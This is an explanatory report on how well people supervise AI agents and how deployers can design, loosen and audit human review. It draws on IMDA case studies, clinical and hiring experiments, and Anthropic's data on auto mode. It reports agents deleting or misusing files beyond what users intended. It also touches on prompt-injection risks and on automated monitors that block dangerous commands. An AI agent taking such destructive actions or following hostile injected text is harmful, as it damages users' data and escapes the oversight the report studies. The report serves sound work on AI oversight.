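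According to IMDA, the drug company MSD sorts AI agents into five levels of agency, which determine how closely it reviews a project before approving it. The lowest-level agents go through a light process, the middle ones need an impact assessment, and higher ones go to specialists who review the system's design. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and won't enable higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

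### When to reopen the decision

Any of the estimates can go out of date. IMDA recommends defining in advance what will trigger a review, and making the review proportionate to the change. A small refinement to an agent's instructions may need only a light check, a new model or more autonomy may need a full one, and a critical change affecting high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) similarly advises updating an assessment after a material change of model, provider or context, and tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes, security incidents and complaints in the meantime. For the retailer, the main triggers would be these:

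| What changed | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| A new or updated model | How often it is wrong, and whether its confidence scores still pick out the mistakes |
| A new tool or wider permissions | The worst loss it could cause |
| A changed use, such as refunds for a new country or for costlier goods | The error rate, the losses and the reviewers' ability to judge the cases |
| An incident or a run of complaints | Whichever estimate the event contradicts, with tighter review in the meantime |
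| A new legal duty | The constraints |

A better model can be a reason for less human involvement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. Once the AI is capable enough, it outperforms a person using it. This happens as soon as the AI is better than the person alone if the overlap is severe, but the AI has to be better by some margin if the overlap is moderate. A review that improved decisions with last year's model may therefore make them worse now. The result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't remove other reasons for involving a person, such as hearing an objection.

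### What justifies loosening

A firm needs better evidence to reduce human involvement than to increase it, because when it stops reviewing cases, it stops seeing most of the mistakes in them. A high score from another AI system isn't enough evidence. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied a workflow in which one AI answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Automatically releasing answers with consistently high scores either broke a 5% limit on errors or automated at most 1.3% of the tasks.

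Their alternative begins with a pilot in which human experts judge the answers that a proposed rule would release. A statistical test then rejects any rule not shown to stay within the limit, and the firm adopts whichever remaining rule automates the most work. As expert judgements accumulated, the average share of tasks automated rose from 2.5% to 24%, with experts handling the rest. About 1.2% of the released answers contained errors.

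The closer a system's true error rate is to the limit, the more expert judgements are needed. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, and Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this. Their guarantee also assumes that new tasks resemble the pilot tasks and that neither AI program changes, so a model update requires new evidence.

Neither a low override rate nor an expectation that the system will improve can by itself justify reducing human oversight. The override rate may be low only because reviewers have stopped checking the system's work. IMDA describes how employees at Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects this control to become unnecessary as the agent improves. Before removing the control, the company could run the agent on stored hostile messages in a test environment and check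 whether it still discloses anything confidential.

Loosening controls in stages limits the damage if the evidence turns out to be wrong. When GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025, it limited them to its own staff and lower-risk systems, and didn't allow connections to outside tools through MCP, a common protocol. It then built central logging, tested its safeguards against simulated attacks and began extending access to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. IMDA's account doesn't give the error rate or number of incidents that would have stopped the expansion, and a deployer copying the method should set those figures before each stage.

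The retailer should also check a random sample of the requests it no longer routinely reviews. Checking two hundred a month would take ten hours and cost $600. At the original error rate among unflagged requests, careful reviewers would expect to find about two mistakes in each monthly sample. If they began finding six or seven, the retailer would have good reason to widen the review again.

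## How well people catch AI errors

The retailer's calculation assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of the agent's mistakes, but real reviewers can do far worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid software testers reviewed a coding agent's commands one by one. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it.

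A catch rate also means little without the rate at which reviewers overturn correct decisions, and many experiments measure only one of the two.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012 to count the cases in which a person first judges correctly, then switches to the machine's wrong answer after seeing it. That measure leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway. It also leaves out omissions, such as when a recruiter overlooks a strong applicant because the tool didn't put them forward.

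People leave AI errors uncorrected partly because correcting them takes more work than accepting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to start from it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but they were more susceptible to its errors when its output came early and with little help interpreting it.

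Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as reviewers handle more approval requests. Each request interrupts the reviewer and nearly all are harmless, so approving them becomes a habit. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not account for all of that drop, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving requests quickly from the start. It also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

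People who stop doing a task gradually lose skill at it, and become worse at noticing when a machine has done it badly. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found a decline in doctors' skill at four Polish endoscopy centres. Before the centres introduced AI that spots growths in the bowel, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

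The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several of these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. The person gets the hardest cases, with less practice and less knowledge of what the system has just been doing. A more reliable machine makes this worse, because the person steps in less often. The Air France pilots were in this position when their autopilot disconnected and they had to fly by hand.

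### Doctors with AI advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI system's answers and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

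That looks like a success for human review, but the study's counts imply that the software alone would have been right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | 577 | 67 |
| **Software wrong** | 31 | 61 |

The physicians corrected 31 decisions that the software got wrong, but got 67 wrong that the software got right. Taking the software's answer every time would have been more accurate on these questions. However, the questions were written and multiple-choice, and a physician at a bedside may know things that a written question leaves out.

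Wrong answers were more persuasive when a citation seemed to support them. In cases where the software was wrong and physicians were right at first, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the software, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the misleading citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, a deployer shouldn't assume that showing reviewers the evidence will make them more sceptical.

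Reviewers also ignore good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US generalist physicians to write treatment plans for six real consultation cases each. They handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. AI access improved the plans, but the plans still scored below those the leading models wrote alone, partly because physicians often left out useful recommendations the AI had given them. Adding those recommendations would have produced plans better than either the physician's or the AI's, because the physicians also contributed something the AI lacked.

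Other trials had similar results. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but physicians using AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations, the clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't solve the problem.

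*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) reports an experiment with radiologists. On average, AI predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate, while information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. If a shadow on an X-ray misleads both the radiologist and the software, their agreement is no reason to trust the reading. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these habits, a hospital should usually give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

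### Hiring, lending and bail

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington study, presented in October 2025, in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations favoured one race, the participants' choices did too, even if the bias was only moderate.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which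 kind of AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Those without AI favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference but didn't remove bias over nationality. The generic AI led people to discriminate against both women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues don't call this automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice. People can therefore distrust an AI system in general and still follow it when its advice is unfair.

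Some participants may have noticed the discrimination and gone along with it. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and in the researchers' tests the generic hiring AI predicted performance with 91% accuracy and the fair one with 85%. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A recruiter with a target to meet has a similar motive. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

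In an older experiment with similar results, Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score didn't make their decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them.

### The 2024 baseline

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Combining people and AI tended to help when people outperformed the AI and to hurt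 when the AI outperformed people.

Later work mostly supports that last finding, which matters more now that AI more often outperforms the person working with it. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, which was far from the best model available in 2026, and it still beat the dermatologists. In the new trials in both dermatology and general practice, physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting or omitting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

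The meta-analysis is less useful to people deploying AI agents, because in most of its experiments a person received one recommendation and made one decision. Someone supervising an agent may have hundreds of small actions to check in an afternoon.

### Reviewing what agents do

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with 12 interviews, in which people described approving an agent's work without reading it, often because earlier work had been good. The researchers then ran a controlled study in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the check missed.

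People readily noticed the faults that made a check fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 that didn't. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so laziness doesn't explain the misses very well. But they checked for a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35. In five of those 35, the person misread the evidence on the screen. When people missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases, so an employer can't find the weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they feel.

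A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

Anthropic's August 2026 test compared how well people and software catch dangerous commands. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each action by default. Auto mode replaced this with an automated check that decides which actions to block. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught six, or about 5%. Adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

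Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands in this experiment, so it gives only half of what the retailer's formula needs. But even at three times the testers' catch rate, most of the dangerous commands would still have run.

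Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence that they miss errors than it looks, because most of the commands are probably safe. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, since they can form an opinion about a plan but may find a single command hard to interpret.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including real losses, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval ("YOLO mode"), and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide; some reports fell into both groups. One prompt asked for permission to run setup.py, which looks routine but could contain any instructions, so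 reading the prompt carefully wouldn't help much.

These reports can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because people don't post about approval prompts that worked. Poor human review was seldom the only cause of the failures they describe. The agent's model contributed to 168 of the 290 cases, and the software that runs the agent and enforces its permissions contributed to 218.

### Two readings of the usage data

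Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

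Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, people move from being in the loop to being over it, which is a sensible way to manage a competent assistant.

The same figures are compatible with complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections about 32% of the time, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time, and in other cases because they had all the help they needed. Interruptions might also rise without users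 becoming more vigilant, because users who no longer see approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they could otherwise have refused.

Anthropic offers further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

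Choosing between the readings requires knowing how many harmful actions were not stopped under each style of supervision. Anthropic's August figures come closer to measuring this. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and auto mode adds an automated check that the older full automatic approval didn't have. The figures support replacing manual approval with a good automated check, but provide little evidence about people who simply turned approval off.

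### Can oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green, a co-author of the pretrial experiment, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requirements for human oversight can do harm. After surveying 41 policies, Green argued roughly as follows:

1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do the overseeing that the policies expect.
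3. So the condition doesn't prevent the harms that made the algorithms risky.
4. It does reassure officials and the public, which makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt, and it moves the blame from those who chose the algorithm to front-line staff.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

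The experiments since 2022 support the second step, though they show that people do catch some errors. The fourth step is harder to test because it depends on what an agency would have done without the oversight requirement. It might have dropped the algorithm, or used it with nobody checking. Michigan's unemployment agency made many of its fraud accusations with nobody checking. The accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong less often, but still far too often. Green warns that an agency could cite this kind of improvement to defend a system it should have scrapped.

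Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users have to pursue their own goal while following a plan that changes as it runs, judging each request and anticipating side effects. Most can't keep up with all of this, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. They also do less of the underlying work and gradually become less able to judge it.

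The system may then adapt to its tired reviewers. Developers often train and assess AI systems using people's reactions, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident, simplified plans, which make the next review less thorough. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and haven't observed it in a deployed product.

They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long sequence. Agents are also changing faster than people can learn how they behave. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because a tired reader may not use an explanation, or may trust it too much. The dermatologists' response to misleading citations supports this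 point.

There is less evidence of lasting damage, and much of it comes from older kinds of automation and from self-reports. One person in the *Looks Fine to Me* interviews said that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but in the controlled study that followed, experience with agents had no measurable association with catching faults. Heavy users did no better or worse than light users, which counts against both easy adaptation and rapid decline. Participants also improved during the study, fixing 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first solutions performed.

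### When a person adds something

Experience with Python, the language used in the tasks, helped people fix silent faults, but experience with agents did not. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident. There were only six beginners, but it is hardly surprising that a reviewer has to know the work well enough to guess where it might go wrong.

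People also help when they have information that the machine lacks, such as the patient histories that improved the radiologists' readings. A recruiter who sees only the same CV as the software adds much less, because the same details may mislead both.

More accurate systems make it harder for a reviewer to be worth having. The retailer's reviewers catch 70% of mistakes and overturn 1% of correct decisions. If the agent improves and the reviewers don't, the results for 10,000 refund decisions look like this:

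| Agent's error rate | Mistakes caught | Correct decisions overturned | Effect of review on total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 140 | 98 | 42 fewer |
| 1% | 70 | 99 | 29 more |
| 0.2% | 14 | About 100 | About 86 more |

When the system's error rate is below about 1.4%, these reviewers add more errors than they remove, even ignoring the cost of their time. In practice they might also catch a smaller share of errors, since those that a good system still makes are often hard to spot. For example, Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed than on the rest.

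A deployer may still have good reason to keep people involved after a system becomes accurate. One missed error may do far more harm than one wrongly blocked action, and reviewers who understand the work may rarely overturn a correct decision. A more capable agent may also take on more work with wider permissions, so the total harm can grow while the error rate falls.

### Approving each action or watching the whole

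None of these studies randomly assigned people either to approve an agent's actions or to watch it and interrupt, so a deployer has to infer from other results how the two approaches compare.

Human oversight appears to work worst when a person must approve a long series of small, technical actions. The interruptions are frequent, errors are rare, and the prompts reveal little. Anthropic's test suggests that this kind of review stops only a small share of dangerous commands. Many users also skip it, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

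The case for approval is better at a few points where the person can understand what is at stake. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with such decisions. But users may reject a plan over taste, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans were faulty.

Putting a person over the loop avoids the stream of prompts, but it works only if the person can see problems while someone can still fix them. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell what the user knew, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately. But of the cases where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% were unrecoverable. A user who notices a deletion a second too late still loses the files. The true share of harm that people notice is probably lower than 83%, because people can't report a loss they haven't discovered.

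Speed also limits human oversight. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way groups of agents can fail. For irreversible actions, the evidence therefore favours a technical block or a rare, well-informed approval over watching. For reversible actions, watching seems at least as good as approving each one, and it takes much less effort.

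Neither arrangement does much about discrimination spread across many decisions that each look reasonable. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made every choice themselves and were warned about the AI's bias, but their choices still reflected it.

Most of this evidence comes from doctors answering written cases and programmers working for an hour or two. The researchers often planted the errors, and much of the data on agents comes from a company that sells one. Few long-term studies of skill exist. The hiring experiments measured whose advice people followed, not how often recruiters reading a rejected application notice that the rejection was wrong. The hiring firm would have to find that out using its own recruiters and files.

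## Designing and auditing the human role

Before the hiring firm tests its recruiters, it should check whether anyone could do the job it has given them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to do this in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person achieves it if and only if they can change the outcome (causal power), know enough to see when and how to change it (epistemic access), are in a fit state to act (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

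### How a role fails

A reviewer without causal power can watch the system but can't change what happens. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a right to object that the organisation ignores by default. A recruiter also has a pseudo-option if they can reverse a rejection on the screen only after the e-mail has gone out. How much power a reviewer needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard the software's recommendation.

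Epistemic access requires the recruiter to know what the tool does, where it tends to go wrong and what will happen after an override, but not to know everything. Having the whole application on the screen doesn't guarantee this knowledge. A recruiter who doesn't know that the tool misreads career breaks may look at the right page and notice nothing odd.

Self-control can fail through no fault of the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Lack of sleep has the same effect.

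The fourth condition rules out a prejudiced admissions officer who overrides the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. Suppose a manager must correct unfairness in a hiring tool and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If correcting the unfairness requires inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't fully do both.

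Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible. People seem to notice when they lack these conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague how much power or knowledge the conditions require, because it varies with the job. A firm can inspect its permissions, screens, rotas and incentives, but only a test will reveal that a recruiter with the full file has misread it and doesn't know the rejection was wrong.

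### Where the system should stop

IMDA recommends four kinds of checkpoint. The last column applies them to a recruiting agent.

| Checkpoint | IMDA's examples | For a recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in healthcare or law | Rejecting an applicant |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending messages, making payments | Sending the rejection e-mail |
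| Atypical behaviour | Opening a database outside its work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Opening payroll records, or rejecting a far larger share of applicants than usual |
| Limits set by the user | Purchases above a sum the user chooses | Contacting anyone who works for the firm's own clients |

The firm can list the first two kinds before launch. It needs a record of normal behaviour to catch atypical behaviour, but an agent that has been unfair from the start will look normal by that record. IMDA presents user-set limits as an addition to the organisation's own, so a recruiter should be able to tighten the firm's rules but not loosen them.

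One action can meet several of these tests. The software rejects an applicant and sends the e-mail in separate steps, but the recruiter makes only one decision and should get one request covering both. A second request would interrupt the recruiter again without giving them anything new to judge.

### What to ask the reviewer

IMDA advises keeping each request short and clear, leaving out long logs and raw data but including useful facts such as the risk or a confidence score. For example, "Run batch 14, threshold 62?" is short but gives the recruiter almost no information. A better request would be: "Send rejection e-mails to 950 applicants. You cannot recall them. 41 scored within two points of the cutoff, and the tool could not read 12 CVs." The recruiter can then open those 53 files first.

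The reviewer's response options should suit the decision. IMDA suggests a plain yes or no for simple actions, such as access to a database. Letting the reviewer edit an agent's plan before work starts may be more productive, since a plan can be mostly right. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects.

It matters that reviewers have to justify agreeing with the system as well as overriding it. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to log each override with the reasons for it. That record is useful, but a busy recruiter has a reason to agree with the system if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing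 takes a paragraph. The firm could ask for one sentence in either case, or have someone else write up the overrides.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the system's, which avoids anchoring and leaves a record for later audits. This takes too long for 950 files but is feasible for a shortlist of 50 or for a sample.

IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action if no approver responds, or if an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. An approver who doesn't respond may have no objection, or may not have seen the request. If silence counts as consent, the agent has the most freedom when supervision has broken down. Refusal can also do harm, so some agents need a deputy approver. Without one, a payroll agent would pay nobody while the finance director is ill.

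### Enforced limits

A model interprets an instruction in a prompt along with the rest of its input. It may misinterpret the instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or follow hostile text from a web page instead. An access control works outside the model, so if the database rejects every attempt to write, the model can't change the data whatever it outputs. IMDA adds that different users write different prompts, whereas a rule in the system applies to everyone. It also recommends building any fixed procedure into the workflow instead of asking the agent to follow it.

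IMDA's framework includes an example from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before the company's payroll agent runs each month, the human-resources director issues a digital credential specifying which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives only reference codes in place of salaries and bank details, so a hostile prompt can't extract the actual data from it.

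Such a limit stops only what someone thought to specify. The ceiling would block a transfer that was far too large, but it wouldn't stop the agent from overpaying one employee and underpaying another. IMDA accepts that some risks, such as harmful content, are too varied for fixed rules and may need a model to detect them. It recommends adding monitoring or human review where a limit is unreliable. This suggests that the system should enforce the rules the firm can state exactly, while people handle what takes judgement.

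### Tencent's CodeBuddy

CodeBuddy is a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent built and its engineers use. The only account of its design in IMDA's framework is the company's own. Its default permissions depend on the type of action:

| Action | Default | How long an approval lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval | – |
| Edit files | Approval | One session |
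| Run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) | Approval | Permanently, for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the network | Approval | Not stated |
| Use an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny | Not stated, but a newly connected tool server needs a separate trust check |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for a prototype with no access to live systems, and stricter ones for a project that handles passwords or sensitive data.

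Approval for a shell command lasts longer than approval for a file edit, even though a shell command can do far more, so one careless click could remain in force for the life of a project. Users who tire of prompts often grant standing approvals. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have either switched off its permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. CodeBuddy partly addresses this by monitoring for suspicious commands, and it can ask again even if the user has approved a similar one. For example, it can stop a familiar command for fetching documentation if someone has attached a second command that writes an unexpected file.

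CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, it describes a database backup as "a read-only operation". That is accurate for the original database, but the command also creates a full copy, and the explanation omits who can open that copy. If the agent writes its own explanations, it will also misdescribe any command it has misunderstood. A deployer could have separate software list the files, recipients and sums that an action affects, and show the agent's description alongside that list.

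Tencent doesn't report how often its engineers refuse a request or how many harmful commands they miss, so the case is evidence of a careful design but doesn't show how well the design works.

### X0PA's hiring checkpoints

The recruitment-software company X0PA also supplied its own account. It places its two human approvals at shortlisting and final selection, where the consequences for applicants are greatest. It gives users the reasons for each ranking and trains them in how its agents fail. The agents may misinterpret an unusual career path, be less certain about someone with little recorded history, or miss context in an interview. Users can override a recommendation, and their feedback can refine the system.

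The shortlisting checkpoint could still be a formality for most applicants, even if managers carefully review the ones they select. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the British regulator ICO, covers employers that used automated recruitment tools and said managers made the decisions. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score read the "green" candidates carefully, looked at some of the "amber" ones, and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them.

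The regulator didn't say that X0PA's customers behave this way. A customer could check by comparing how long its recruiters keep high- and low-scoring files open and how often they reverse each kind of recommendation. It could also hide the scores for a sample of candidates. If recruiters then put forward many people they would otherwise have rejected, they had been deferring to the scores.

Recruiters' overrides also need checking if they are used to refine the system, because a prejudiced or careless recruiter's mistakes can then spread to applicants that recruiter never sees. The ICO recommends a process for reviewing and overturning human decisions, in case there is "one rogue human reviewer".

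### Override rates and response times

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without thinking, and a short response time may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Neither is conclusive, since good reviewers rarely override an accurate system, and an expert can settle an easy case quickly.

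The retailer's refund agent shows how little an override rate reveals. With the same symbols as before, where p is the agent's error rate, d the share of mistakes that reviewers catch and f the share of correct decisions they overturn,

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

With the original figures (p is 2%, d is 70% and f is 1%), the retailer's dashboard would show an override rate of about 2.4%. It would show the same rate if the agent were wrong 7.3% of the time and reviewers caught only 20% of its mistakes. If reviewers checked all 10,000 requests, 60 mistakes would get through in the first case and about 580 in the second.

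Trends are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also propose checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. But reviewers can spend time on a review and still fail, like the programmers who checked their agents' code and missed its faults.

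IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. A recruiter who almost never overrides the tool may be inattentive, or may handle vacancies for which the tool works well. Assigning files to recruiters at random makes the comparison fairer.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. Recruiters who must override 3% of decisions can reverse a few borderline ones at random, and those who must spend a minute on each file can leave it open while they do something else.

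### Planted errors and blind review

The retailer can separate the two explanations by planting decisions it already knows to be wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of them, the reassuring explanation is plausible, and if they catch 20%, it isn't. Including decisions known to be correct gives f as well, and the retailer can then estimate the agent's error rate:

p = (override rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain why a test must count false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. They recommend a standard measure from signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which combines the two rates:

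d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who guesses scores zero. The retailer's reviewers, who caught 70% of errors and rejected 1% of correct decisions, score about 2.85. A reviewer who caught 90% of errors but rejected 20% of correct decisions would score about 2.12, because they would catch more errors but be worse at distinguishing correct decisions from incorrect ones.

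The planted cases must be new to the reviewers, have right answers that someone independent has established, and do no harm if approved. In its study of dangerous commands, Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The hiring firm could plant an invented strong applicant among the rejections, with an e-mail address that the firm controls.

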